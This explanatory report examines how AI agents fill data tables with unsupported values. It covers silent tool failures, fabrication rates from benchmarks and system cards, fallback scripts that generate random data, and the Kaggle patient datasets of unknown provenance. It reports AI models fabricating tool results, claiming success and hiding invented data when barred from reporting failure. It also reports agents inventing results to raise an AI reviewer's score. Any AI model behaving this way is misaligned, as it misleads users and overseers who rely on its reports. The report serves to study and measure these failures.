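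In the library table, similar rules could reject negative opening hours or a page about a different branch. They couldn't catch an outdated value of 38, because that is a normal number of hours. Panthi and Abdelfattah found the same weakness when they used failures modelled on real incidents. Their system detected about 46% of these, compared with 79.6% of ToolMaze's silent failures. On one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 failures that broke a rule about structured values but only 6 of 27 in which the corruption was inside plausible text.

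Kaynar and colleagues also use a monitor that compares the values in the final answer with the tools' output, and sends the answer back if none of its values appear in that output. The monitor also recalculates some totals, and a stronger model checks for mistakes during the run. Together, these checks reduced the fabrication rate from 17.3% to 10.8%. When the data was incomplete, the rate fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total of six months' visits matches the six months of data the tool returned, even though other months are missing.

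A tool can also return valid data about the wrong thing. Gurram changed one detail in the first tool call of a run, for example replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. In runs where every call executed without an error, the rate of wrong answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The agents rarely repeated the call with the correct detail. In the library table, the equivalent error would be giving the opening hours of a Marsh Street Library in another town. Gurram suggests comparing the details of each executed call with the names in the user's request.

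The checker can fail silently too. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a service that extracts values from technical datasheets and then searches the source for each quoted value. It raises a flag only if the search tool reports an error. If the search works but doesn't find the value, the service raises no flag, although that result should cause concern.

### Rates in newer models

AI companies also test for this behaviour and publish some results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the model gets a task that would normally require a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the final answers of the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to acknowledge this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra's.

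OpenAI also used coding tasks selected to provoke false reports, such as claims that the model had checked its work or had access to a tool. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. OpenAI ran both tests without the instructions it normally uses in its products to discourage such behaviour, and it doesn't expect the coding rates to match those in ordinary use. It has since updated some of the card's alignment tests. The ratios suggest a real improvement, but a user can't work out from them how many cells in a table to doubt.

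Anthropic reports that hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But hallucination covers much more than misreported tool results, and Sonnet 5 had the highest false-success rate of the six models in Zhu and colleagues' tests without special instructions. Its rate fell to 3.0% with the plain instruction, so the problem was easy to correct in those tests.

Anthropic has also tested prompts that call for a tool the model doesn't have. Claude Mythos Preview avoided hallucination on 84.8% of them, compared with 26.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third party's notes on the Mythos Preview system card.

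### Why training might produce this behaviour

One possible explanation is that training rewards answers more than reports of failure. Suppose a grader gives one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A model that guesses correctly 10% of the time scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by reporting that the tool failed. That reward would favour guessing, even though 90% of the guesses were wrong.

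Sethi and colleagues point out that common tool-use benchmarks count both a made-up value and an honest failure report as incorrect. Gurram found a worse case. A scoring rule that looked for words from a reference text gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4%, because its made-up answers contained the right city or event name. When Gurram checked the tool calls and values, the same runs scored 5.6%. A reward based on the word-matching rule would have reinforced fabrication, but these are evaluation scores and don't show that any company trained a model this way.

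In a related explanation, OpenAI considers it plausible that deceiving users is a sign of a general tendency to put completing the task ahead of other safety considerations. The high rates for forced choices fit this explanation, as do the results with the status line, which gives the model an acceptable way to finish without a value. But a model that follows instructions too literally would behave the same way, because a forced choice and a prompt to answer from the tool's value both call for an answer.

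Some fabrication may be explainable without rewards. A model learns to continue text, and the likely continuation of a search request is a result followed by an answer. The runs in Gurram's harness seem to fit this, since the model kept writing past the point where the tool should have run. The difference between Qwen2.5-14B's two interfaces also suggests that training on a specific tool-call format teaches a model where to stop.

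In other cases, the model may not notice the problem. This explanation has the best experimental support, at least for incomplete data, because telling the agents to be honest didn't reduce fabrication there. When Kaynar and colleagues stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before acting, fabrication with incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%, and the overall rate rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Writing out their reasoning apparently helped the agents notice that something was missing. Training a model to reason may not always help, though, since Gurram cites research in which models with enhanced reasoning hallucinated tools more often.

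None of these experiments changed how a model was trained, so they can't show which explanation is right. The closest evidence comes from comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes throughout training, from the choice of training data to the grading of answers. OpenAI also penalised cheating that arose in training tasks. But Astra is also more capable, so its lower rates could come from detecting failures more often as well as from different rewards.

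## Estimated and simulated values

Some users want values that no source contains. A council planning its budget may need a rough figure for Marsh Street's visits in a year when nobody counted them. An analyst may want to fill the gaps in a column by a fixed rule (imputation), such as using the average for libraries of the same size. A developer may want 200 invented libraries to test a website. These values cause no trouble as long as people can tell them from retrieved ones. People can't do that if a table mixes 170 visitor counts from annual reports with 30 unlabelled estimates.

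### Data that people make up on purpose

Synthetic data is generated by a model or algorithm rather than collected from the world. Public institutions have long used it to let researchers analyse population data without exposing anyone's details, according to *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski, 2024). People also use it when real data is scarce or biased. They normally judge it by how useful it is for a task and how closely it resembles real data in the ways that matter for that task.

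Data from a language model is harder to judge. Rossi and colleagues point out that developers train these models to predict text, not to reproduce a particular dataset, and that researchers usually can't inspect the training data. They also cite evidence that a model can give different outputs for the same input, even with settings meant to prevent this. Two requests for an estimate of Marsh Street's visits could therefore produce two different figures, and there would be no real count to check them against.

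A model can keep synthetic data open to inspection by writing a script that generates the table. *FASTGEN* (2025) describes a system that does this and gives the user the script. The script might take city names from Faker, a package for generating realistic test data, and make up addresses by joining random numbers to street names. Anyone who reads the script can see that the addresses are invented. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing data to train language models, gives every synthetic item a provenance record that includes the source text, if there was one. Both methods work only while the script or record stays with the data.

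### Testing an idea on a table the model fills in

Do horror writers have worse childhoods than other writers? A proper answer would require reading hundreds of biographies. Zabaleta and Lehman (2025), in *Simulating Tabular Datasets through LLMs to Rapidly Explore Hypotheses about Real-World Entities*, which they first released in November 2024, proposed having a model fill in a table about real people to see whether the idea is worth pursuing:

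1. The user describes the hypothesis, and the model suggests properties to measure, such as whether a writer's parents divorced.
2. The user or the model lists the people, for example 100 well-known horror writers and 100 other well-known writers.
3. The model estimates each property for each person.
4. In an optional step, the model reviews each value and confirms or corrects it.
5. Ordinary statistical software looks for patterns in the table.

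If an interesting pattern turns up, the researcher then collects real data. Zabaleta and Lehman compared the model's values with reference values on three subjects:

| Subject | What the model estimated | Agreement with the reference values |
|---|---|---|
| 101 animals | 16 features, such as whether the animal has feathers | 92.3% correct on average |
| 50 countries | Ten population and governance statistics | Average correlation of 0.74, or 0.77 with a better prompt |
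| 40 football and tennis players | Age at peak performance and number of major injuries | Correlations of 0.63 and 0.58 |

These results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. For the countries, the correlation rose from 0.22 with Llama-3-8B to 0.64 with the larger Llama-3-70B, so current models would probably do better than all three.

A correlation of 1 means two sets of values rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. Correlation doesn't measure whether individual values are right. If a model overestimated every library's visits by 30%, the correlation with the real counts would be 1, even though every cell would be wrong. Such a table could still help someone explore whether libraries with longer hours get more visits, but it couldn't be used to look up Marsh Street's visit count.

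The tables preserved some real patterns. A simple classifier trained on the simulated animal features predicted the animals' real types with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for one trained on the real features, a difference of three animals in a test set of only about 30. Asking the model directly for the correlations worked poorly, with estimates off by an average of 0.32 for the animals and 0.48 for the countries. Having the model fill in the table first apparently drew out more of its knowledge than asking for a conclusion.

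The comparison for the athletes is weaker than it looks, because the reference values for peak age came from Perplexity, an AI search service. To justify this, Zabaleta and Lehman asked Perplexity for the birthplaces of 20 lesser-known players in the Spanish football league, and it got all 20 right. They also asked ChatGPT, as an example of querying a model directly, and it got 10 right. That small check is probably a better guide to the library table than the correlations, because Marsh Street is obscure, as those players are and countries are not.

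Zabaleta and Lehman caution that the method depends on how well the training data covers the subject, and that a researcher will probably still need real data or an experiment to confirm a finding. They acknowledge that the model may have memorised some of the test data, since models recognise the animal dataset. They call all the values simulated, but their tables probably mix several kinds. The model presumably recalled that vampire bats have teeth, estimated some of the country statistics, and may have had no evidence for some players' injuries. The tables don't show which values are which, which is acceptable when everyone knows a table is a rough draft but not when a user takes it for research.

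### Estimates nobody asked for

*AgentAM* (Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani, 2026) measured how a model responds when the tool that should supply its figures is missing. The AgentAM system helps engineers choose settings for a machine that prints metal parts by melting powder with a laser. An engineer might ask what will happen at a laser power of 300 watts and a speed of 800 millimetres per second. The language model, Claude Opus 4.5, passes these settings to software that predicts how much molten metal will spatter and whether the part is likely to have defects. With the tools connected, all 385 answers with a scored spatter value matched the software's output to within 1%.

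Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani then removed the tools and ran the same 145 prompts five times each, for a total of 725 runs. They did this with three system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model.

With AgentAM's normal system prompt, the model never disclosed in the 725 runs that it lacked access to the tools. In 80.4% of them, it wrote a made-up tool call as ordinary text. Most of these answers ended there, so the engineer would have received useless code instead of a false prediction. But in 17.5% of all runs, the model also made up the tool's result and reported it. In one case, it reported a "spatter index" of 1.41 with a confidence interval. The system prompt required the model to use tools for every quantitative answer, and Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani think this probably encouraged it to imitate tool use.

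A neutral system prompt described the model only as an assistant for this kind of printing. Another added an instruction to disclose when no predictive model or tool was available and not to invent its outputs. These are the results for the 505 runs in each condition that asked for predictions or recommended settings:

| Response | Neutral prompt | Prompt asking for disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Presented an answer as the output of a model or database | 4.8% | 0.0% |
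| Answered with no hedge and no disclosure | 14.7% | 0.0% |
| Hedged the answer but disclosed nothing | 70.9% | 15.6% |
| Disclosed the missing model, then gave estimates | 0.0% | 69.5% |
| Disclosed the missing model and gave no estimates | 0.0% | 10.1% |
| None of these | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Under the neutral prompt, the model gave a prediction, a verdict on defects or recommended settings in 90% of runs. The 90% isn't a fabrication rate, because the prompt mentioned no tools and a hedged estimate from general knowledge is a reasonable reply to an engineer's question. The clearest fabrications were in the 4.8% of runs, about 24, where the model attributed its answer to a model or database it didn't have. An automatic classifier sorted the answers and agreed with a human reading in 38 of 40 cases.

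Those rates would look worse in a table. In conversation, "branches like this typically get about 40,000 visits a year" is plainly an estimate, but in a column of numbers it becomes 40,000, with no hedge. Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani didn't test tables, but a request for bare values removes the words that made most of these answers honest.

The model also filled in missing details when the tools were working. If an engineer asked for a setting outside the permitted range, the software used the nearest permitted value and reported that value but not the range. In 8 of 50 such runs, the model gave a range with an invented limit. For example, it gave 160 to 240 watts when the real range was 160 to 430. After the developers added the range to the software's output, all 50 answers were correct. A library's page might similarly give closing times but not opening times. If the model assumes that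 every branch opens at nine, the weekly total of opening hours is partly a guess, even though the link beside it leads to a real timetable.

Ajenifujah and Barati Farimani also wrote a filter that checks an answer whenever no tool has returned a usable result. It blocked every answer containing a made-up tool call and none of the 29 answers where there was a good reason not to use a tool. But under the neutral prompt, even an expanded version caught only 62% of the answers without a disclosure, because many of them resemble ordinary advice.

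### When a script makes up the data

An agent often writes code to download a file and process it, and the code may contain a fallback in case the download fails. In the library table, it might look like this:

```
try:
    visits = download("annual_visits.csv")
if that fails:
    visits = 200 random numbers between 20,000 and 90,000

put visits in the "annual visits" column
print "Loaded annual visits for 200 libraries"
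```

If the download fails, the script fills the column with random numbers and prints the same message it prints for real data. The harness correctly reports that the code ran without an error. A model that reads only this report, or another worker that opens the saved file, has no sign that anything went wrong. Running the script again may not reveal the problem. If the script gives the random number generator a fixed starting value, called a seed, it produces the same 200 numbers every time, which can look like confirmation.

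This differs from a model writing a figure after a failed tool call, because an ordinary program supplies the numbers, and the model may have written the fallback code before anything failed. It is also easier to trace, because anyone who kept the script can find the line that generates the random numbers.

*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven models on three tasks with empty or badly incomplete data, where the only right response was to say the task was impossible. In one task, a file of machine sensor readings had nine column headings and no rows. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows, gave a bearing temperature of 62.3°C, and drew up a maintenance schedule for four machines that weren't in the file. The script that generated the readings looked like ordinary data preparation.

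They ran each combination of model and task three times under two sets of instructions:

| Instructions | Runs completed with synthetic data | Runs that didn't disclose it |
|---|---|---|
| Forbade the model to stop, ask for clarification or report failure | 36 of 63 | 13 of 63 |
| The same task without those rules | 35 of 63 | 2 of 63 |

The pressure barely changed how often the models made up data, but it greatly reduced how often they admitted it. The paper says that every model made up data in all three tasks, but its own counts contradict this. The models nearly always made the same choice when a task was repeated, so the 63 runs are closer to 21 independent observations. Across the benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that models often admitted a limitation in a separate section but left the main findings and recommendations unchanged, so disclosure did not always help much. A spreadsheet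 has the same problem if its first sheet contains random numbers and the warning is on its last.

Agents have done similar things in longer research projects. *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce results from physics papers, describes a recurring pattern in which the agent writes plausible simulation code, runs into errors, and then creates the output file from simplified formulas, curves fitted by hand or values typed directly into the code. The instructions prohibited typed-in results. The files had the right format, but some of the data was wrong by orders of magnitude. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that automated research systems sometimes evaluated their methods on datasets they had generated themselves, without disclosing this in the final paper.

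None of these sources gives a rate for tables of web facts. The highest figure in this area comes from MLR-Bench, a test of agents doing machine learning research. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases that MLR-Bench's developers inspected. But a mistake in an experiment can also make a result invalid, so the share with made-up data could be much lower.

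In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) suggests that training rewards also explain why models write such fallbacks, since human feedback may penalise a program that crashes more than one that returns a poor result. He scanned 955 code files attributed to AI and 955 written by people for code that hides its own failures, and found 0.435 serious problems per file in the AI code and 0.242 in the human code. The difference fits his explanation, but he didn't test whether training rewards caused it. He also measured it with his own tool, which counts hidden failures in general rather than made-up data in particular.

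*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes a more direct example of made-up results being rewarded, though during a project rather than in training. When an AI reviewer asked for more experiments, the agent writing the paper often made up the results, and its review score went up. Telling the agent not to invent results wasn't enough to prevent this unless it also had plenty of real results to report.

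The developer of the library table can make the fallback write "NA" in every cell instead of a random number. Then, when the download fails, the column will look broken and someone will investigate.

### Conversions, sums and borrowed values

Many values fall between copying and invention. A useful test is whether another person could start from named sources, repeat a stated step and get the same value. Here are some ways that a value could get into the Marsh Street row:

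| Value | How the system got it | What a reader needs to trace it |
|---|---|---|
| 41,300 visits | Converted "41.3 thousand" on the council's page | The page and the conversion |
| 34 hours a week | Added the daily opening times in the timetable | The page and the sum |
| Opened in 1962 | Subtracted 50 from the year of an anniversary article | The article, the subtraction and the assumption that the anniversary was of the opening |
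| 34 hours a week | Copied the hours of Elm Road, a similar branch | Elm Road's page and the rule for choosing it |
| 40,000 visits | Estimated what a typical branch gets | Nothing the reader can repeat, unless the model names its inputs and method |
| 57,212 visits | Drew a random number | The script and its seed, which contain no evidence about any library |

The conversion is the safest of these, but 41,300 looks more exact than it is because the page supports it only to the nearest hundred. The sum is just as easy to check if the timetable is complete and the system accounted for any lunchtime closure.

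Working out the opening year from the anniversary takes more care. If the 2012 article reports that the library is "in its fiftieth year", the library could have opened in 1962 or 1963. The anniversary might also be of the founding of an earlier library on another site. A reader needs the article's wording as well as its address to judge whether 1962 follows from the text.

Filling in Marsh Street's hours by copying Elm Road's is imputation. It may be a good guess if the same council runs both branches, but a page about Elm Road is not evidence of when Marsh Street is open. A quick check won't catch this, because the link works and the page contains the number 34. If the table labels the value as an estimate based on Elm Road, the user can decide whether to accept it or leave it out of an average it might distort.

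Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, describe similar substitutions by agents that analyse climate data. One agent needed a map separating land from sea for one dataset and borrowed it from a climate model, which distorted the comparison along complicated coastlines without causing an error. Another lost access to a high-resolution version of a model, used an alternative and accurately recorded the change in its log. But the substitution changed what the set of simulations represented, and a user who saw only the result wouldn't have known. These cases come from an audit of 28 incidents in the researchers' own systems, so they don't show how often such substitutions happen.

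A calculation can also be fully traceable but wrong. In another of the incidents, an agent took a climate model's output for the future, subtracted a baseline from a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model), and interpreted the difference as climate change. Both datasets were correct, but the difference also included the climate model's own bias, which nobody noticed until a review. Kuznetsov and colleagues therefore want each dataset labelled with what kind of data it is and what it can validly be compared with. A similar error in the library table would be to divide Marsh Street's visits in 2019 by its opening hours in 2026. Both figures have a source, but the resulting visits per hour wouldn't be true of either year.

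## What happens to people who rely on such tables

Suppose a council analyst wants to know whether libraries with longer hours get more visits. The library table has weekly hours for all 200 libraries, but only 140 of the annual visit counts come from published reports. The model estimated the other 60 from those hours, and the table doesn't show which counts are estimates.

The analyst fits a straight line to the data. Its slope is the number of extra visits a year that go with one extra opening hour a week. Call the true slope b, the slope the model believes in g, and the share of visit counts that the model filled in p. If the gaps are random and the estimates have the same average as the real counts, then on average:

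fitted slope = (1 − p) × b + p × g

This is because the slope of the fitted line is the covariance of hours and visits (a measure of how far they rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the hours (a measure of how spread out they are). With random gaps, the hours are about equally spread out in both groups, so each group affects the slope in proportion to its size.

Suppose each extra hour really goes with 200 more visits (b = 0.2 thousand), the model's estimates assume 800 more (g = 0.8 thousand), and 30% of the values are estimates (p = 0.3). The fitted slope is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, so the analyst reports 380 more visits per hour, 240 of which come from the model's estimates. A larger table, with 20,000 libraries and the same share of estimates, would still give a slope of about 380, and the result would look more precise.

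In Zabaleta and Lehman's simulated tables, where the model supplies every value, p is 1 and the slope is simply g.

Gaps in real data are seldom random, because small branches are probably less likely to publish visit counts. This can distort the fitted slope. Suppose the 60 libraries without counts are open 10 fewer hours a week than the others on average, and hours have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 10 within each group. Even if the model uses the correct slope, the fitted slope falls from 200 to about 113 if all the model's estimates are 5,000 visits too high.

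Estimates also tend to vary less than real counts. Two branches with the same hours can have very different visitor numbers because one is next to a school, but a model given only the hours will produce similar figures for both. In the extreme case, the model fills every gap with the average of the 140 real counts. If those counts have a standard deviation of 20,000, the margin of error for the average is about 3,300 visits. Software that treats all 200 counts as real gives a margin of about 2,300, although the 60 estimates added no information. A range that should contain the true average 95% of the time would then contain it only about 83% of the time.

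Statisticians can handle missing values with multiple imputation, in which they fill each gap several times with different plausible values and see how much the results vary. To do this, they need to know which cells were empty. If the table marked the 60 estimates, the analyst could use this method or leave the estimates out and fit the line to the real counts.

### Two patient datasets with no known source

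The best-documented case of people relying on data of unknown origin involves two tables of patient data on Kaggle, a website where users share datasets. Researchers used them to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of having or developing a disease.

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at Queensland University of Technology (QUT), came across Kaggle while looking for data for his research and could find no information about where its datasets came from. *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (Gibson, White and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. It looked for odd patterns in the data and checked the documentation against nine items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for prediction models. The datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026). Nothing showed when, where, why or how the data was collected.

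According to ERR Novaator's *Inimeste ravi toetavad TI-mudelid põhinevad kohati kahtlastel andmetel*, an Estonian article based on a report in *Nature*, a data scientist in Spain uploaded the stroke data, which covers more than 5,000 people, and attributed it to a confidential source. An engineer in India uploaded the diabetes data, which covers 100,000 people, and declined to name its source for privacy reasons.

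The diabetes data has only 18 different blood glucose values for its 100,000 people. The datasets also contain thousands of duplicate records and very few missing values. Real medical data usually has gaps because patients skip appointments and drop out of studies. In *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, a copy of the stroke data on another repository, only body mass index has missing values, and the instructions describe filling those in.

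Nobody has shown that AI generated either dataset. Gibson and colleagues conclude that they couldn't verify the data's authenticity. The case is evidence of how data without provenance spreads, but not of how often language models produce such data.

### How the data spread

Gibson and colleagues found 125 published studies that built prediction models from the two datasets. According to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*, the studies came from 32 countries, and 67% of the stroke studies and 80% of the diabetes studies made practical recommendations. Eleven of the models became computer or phone tools, and two stroke risk calculators were still online when the article appeared.

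A patent for a medical device cited one model, and three models had evidence of clinical use, though that evidence may consist only of statements in the studies. Retraction Watch's *'Comically bad' datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* describes one paper that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. Nobody knows whether the models harmed any patients. Gibson and colleagues found no policy documents that cited the studies.

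The models also appeared in 86 review articles. Adrian Barnett, a QUT statistician and one of Gibson's co-authors, told Retraction Watch that this has a "laundering effect", because few readers of a review go back to the original data. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review, includes ten studies based on Kaggle data and three based on electronic health records. Kaggle has more than one stroke dataset, so some of the ten may not have used the disputed one.

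Some authors named a source for the stroke data, although the dataset listed none. Two papers attributed the data to clinics in Bangladesh, another to clinical volunteers, and another to health records from the consulting firm McKinsey. Barnett thinks most of these authors were lying, though some may have repeated a claim they hadn't checked. The effect on a reader is the same as when a model adds a plausible link to a value it didn't get from that page.

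When Gibson and Barnett criticised one paper, its corresponding author, Naeem Ramzan, defended the data by listing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. The journal, *Scientific Reports*, retracted the paper in April 2026. According to *Retraction Note* (Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), the authors couldn't provide any further information about the data's provenance or accuracy, and all of them disagreed with the retraction. The journal retracted a second stroke paper in May, and its authors also objected, according to *Retraction Note* (Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi, 2026).

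By 10 July, journals had retracted seven of the 125 articles that used the datasets, less than 6%. New papers kept appearing, including a preprint in early July that justified using the stroke data because it was "widely adopted" and had been used in more than 100 articles. That figure came from Barnett's own work warning about the dataset, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* (2026).

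There is a reasonable argument for using data like this, since a dataset of unknown origin can still show that a program runs. One of the modellers told *Nature* that developers often use public datasets to test their methods, and that her team had no plans to draw clinical conclusions. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* likewise uses its 1,000 records only as a benchmark, and states that it can't confirm whether they are real, partly synthetic or fully synthetic. But most of the 125 studies went further and made practical recommendations.

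### Kaggle's response

Kaggle said it relies on users to describe where their data comes from. It called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" but said the datasets were for benchmarking and development, not for use as primary evidence in medical research. It also said the two datasets didn't break its terms of service. When Gibson reported his concerns, a representative told him that Kaggle was working on ways to make synthetic data easier to recognise, but that it was unclear what response he wanted.

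Kaggle did remove a different dataset, photographs that researchers had used to train programs to detect strokes. Some showed celebrities or people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis that isn't caused by a stroke. Barnett's complaints about the dataset's scientific quality had no effect. He then traced four of the photographs to a Canadian dental journal, which complained about copyright, and Kaggle took the dataset down.

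The dataset's page now shows only an error. Kaggle notifies the uploader when a dataset is removed, but it didn't answer Retraction Watch's question about how it informs the dataset's users. Removal also made the photographs harder to investigate. *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper based on them partly because nobody could verify the data through its original source any more.

The stroke table was still online at the end of July, and removing it now wouldn't remove other versions. *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* (Uddin, 2025) offers 50,000 records that GPT-4o generated, inspired by the original. Its description clearly labels them as synthetic and explains that some values are missing on purpose, so that users can practise handling gaps. Because of those gaps, a copy of the file without its description would lack one of the signs that made Gibson and Barnett suspicious of the original.

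*A Multi-Source Integrated Clinical Dataset for Stroke Risk Prediction* (Elzeki, 2026) describes 143,960 "patient records" combined from three Kaggle datasets on stroke, heart disease and cardiovascular conditions. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* has 22,419 records with the same kinds of columns as the disputed data, including an "Unknown" option for smoking. Neither description shows that the dataset includes the disputed data, and a researcher would have to compare the records to find out.

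Gibson and Barnett chose two datasets that already looked suspicious, so their results don't show how common the problem is on Kaggle, which has more than 550,000 datasets. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes another example, a Kaggle collection of photographs of children taken from websites about autism. Nobody had verified the children's diagnoses, yet more than 90 papers had used the collection by December 2025. Barnett's team now plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether such cases are rare.

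### Harm from tables that AI made

None of these cases involves a person who asked an AI system for a table of web facts and was misled by it. The experiments in earlier sections show that agents produce unsupported values, but not what happens when someone uses those values to make a real decision. The lack of public cases is weak evidence of safety, because users who notice a bad cell will probably correct it and move on, and those who don't notice it have nothing to report.

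A reference in a scientific paper is much like a row in a table, with cells for the authors, title, journal and year, and researchers have counted false references. *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a Columbia University press release carried by Business News This Week, describes an audit of 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. An automated tool checked 21.6 million references and classified 1,135 of them, in 619 papers, as fabricated because it couldn't find the cited title online. Two experts reviewed 400 of the flagged references and confirmed that 85.8% were fabricated.

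The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about 1 in 1,600 in 2023 to 1 in 435 in early 2026. This fits the spread of AI writing tools, but the audit didn't establish how each reference came about. In a separate test by the same team, 26 language models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked for. Fabricated references are far rarer in published papers, perhaps because most authors don't get references from language models or remove the false ones before publication.

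At the time of the audit, journals had retracted only two of the 619 papers, even though references are easy to check by having a program look up their titles in a database. No database lists the correct annual visits for every branch library, so false values in that column would be much harder to count.

### What a wrong cell can cost

The harm from a wrong value depends on what people do with the table. Someone choosing a library to visit on Saturday might shortlist three and check their websites before leaving. If the table is wrong about one of them, they lose a minute. They'll miss any library that the table wrongly lists as closed on Saturdays, but they can still find somewhere to go.

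A business decision can concentrate the errors if it selects the highest values in a column. Suppose a company wants to put vending machines in every branch with more than 60,000 visits a year. Only 10 of the 170 real counts are that high. The other 30 values are random numbers between 20,000 and 90,000 that a script generated when its download failed, and about 13 of those will exceed 60,000. The company will therefore choose about 23 branches, more than half of them because of invented figures. Only 15% of the column is invented, but the invented values are much more likely than the real ones to exceed 60,000.

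When a study is published, its wrong values affect people who never see the table. A reader of the council analyst's report gets the slope of 380, and someone who cites the report passes on that number without the 60 estimates behind it. Such errors can take a long time to correct. In the Kaggle case, *Scientific Reports* published Ramzan and his colleagues' paper in May 2024 and retracted it almost two years later.

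Tests of a prediction model can miss errors in its training data, because developers usually test the model on records held out from the same dataset. If someone made up the data with a simple formula linking age to stroke, a model could learn the formula and score very well on the test, even if it were useless for real patients. Duplicate records make the test even less reliable, because the same "patient" can appear in both the training and test data. People can then use the model without the dataset, and its predictions don't show what data it learned from.

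Gibson and colleagues warn that poor predictions from medical models can lead doctors to deny patients treatment they need or give them treatment they don't. A doctor who uses a risk calculator is several steps away from the data. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Medical Republic, Graham Walker, a founder of the medical calculator company MDCalc, blamed people at every stage, from the modellers to the writers of review articles, for assuming that those before them had done the work.

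### The cost of checking

AI companies and users often reply that people should simply check the results. Whether that is practical depends on how long it takes compared with collecting the values by hand. Suppose it takes three minutes to find a value from scratch and one minute to open a link and confirm that the page contains the value. These times are only assumptions, but they show how much depends on the link:

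| Task | Minutes per cell | Hours for 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Collect the values by hand | 3 | 50 |
| Check values that have links | 1 | About 17 |
| Check values without links | 3 | 50 |

When a link fails, the user also has to find the value from scratch. Doing this for 100 of the 1,000 cells adds five hours, for a total of about 22. That is still less than half the time it takes to collect everything by hand. With these times, checking is quicker than collecting as long as fewer than two-thirds of the links fail.

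If a table has no links, a user who wants to verify all of it has to search for every value, so the AI has saved them hardly any work on the cells. The AI's list of libraries may still be valuable, but most of the time saved by asking for a table without sources comes from not checking it.

Real times will vary. Someone might confirm 200 addresses from one directory page in a few minutes, but take longer to find an annual visits figure on page 40 of a council report. Checking the links also doesn't show whether a linked page is wrong or whether the table is missing libraries. People make mistakes when they collect data too, as Wong and colleagues' human participants did, so a hand-made table isn't a perfect standard.

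Counting the different glucose values in the Kaggle data would have taken one line of code, and Gibson has little sympathy for researchers who skipped such basic checks. But these checks can only give reasons for doubt. No user could confirm that the stroke patients were real while the source stayed confidential. Someone has to confirm this when the data is collected. The Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, for example, employs full-time staff to validate new data before adding it to its databases.

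Researchers save time by double-checking only part of their data. In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, two reviewers independently extracted data from a random 10% of the studies. After they agreed on more than 90% of it, one of them extracted the rest alone. For the library table, repeating 10% of the work by hand would take about five hours.

That method works best when one person follows the same procedure throughout. But an AI-made table may contain retrieved addresses and simulated visit counts, so finding the addresses correct is no reason to trust the visit counts. A user with limited time should check a large enough sample of each column separately, starting with the cells that affect the decision. The vending machine company, for instance, could check its 23 chosen branches in little more than an hour, even without links, and would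 find that about 13 of the visit counts had no source.

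## What tests on the finished table can show

Someone who has the library table but no log or access to the model can still look for odd patterns in the values, open any links and check some cells by hand. These checks reveal more about where the values came from when different ways of filling a cell tend to produce more distinct results.

### A limit on every test

For a test that flags values as simulated, the true-positive rate is the share of simulated values it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of retrieved values it flags. Flagging at random makes the two rates equal, so the gap between them measures how much better the test is than guessing.

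The total variation distance puts a ceiling on that gap. Let P(x) be the probability that simulation produces the value x, and Q(x) the probability that retrieval does. Then, adding over every possible value:

TV = ½ × sum of |P(x) − Q(x)|

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if both routes give every value the same probability, and 1 if no value can come from both. Each value that the test flags adds P(x) to the true-positive rate and Q(x) to the false-positive rate. The gap between the two rates is therefore largest when the test flags exactly the values where P(x) is greater than Q(x), and it then equals TV.

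The argument applies to any kind of data. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used it for text, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) applies it to student essays. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) stresses that a better detector can't remove the overlap between two sources, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell them apart.

The AI could have produced Marsh Street's opening year by recall or by retrieval. If both routes give 1962, the distance between them is zero, and no test of the value can identify the route better than guessing. Testing all 200 opening years doesn't help if the two routes agree on every one.

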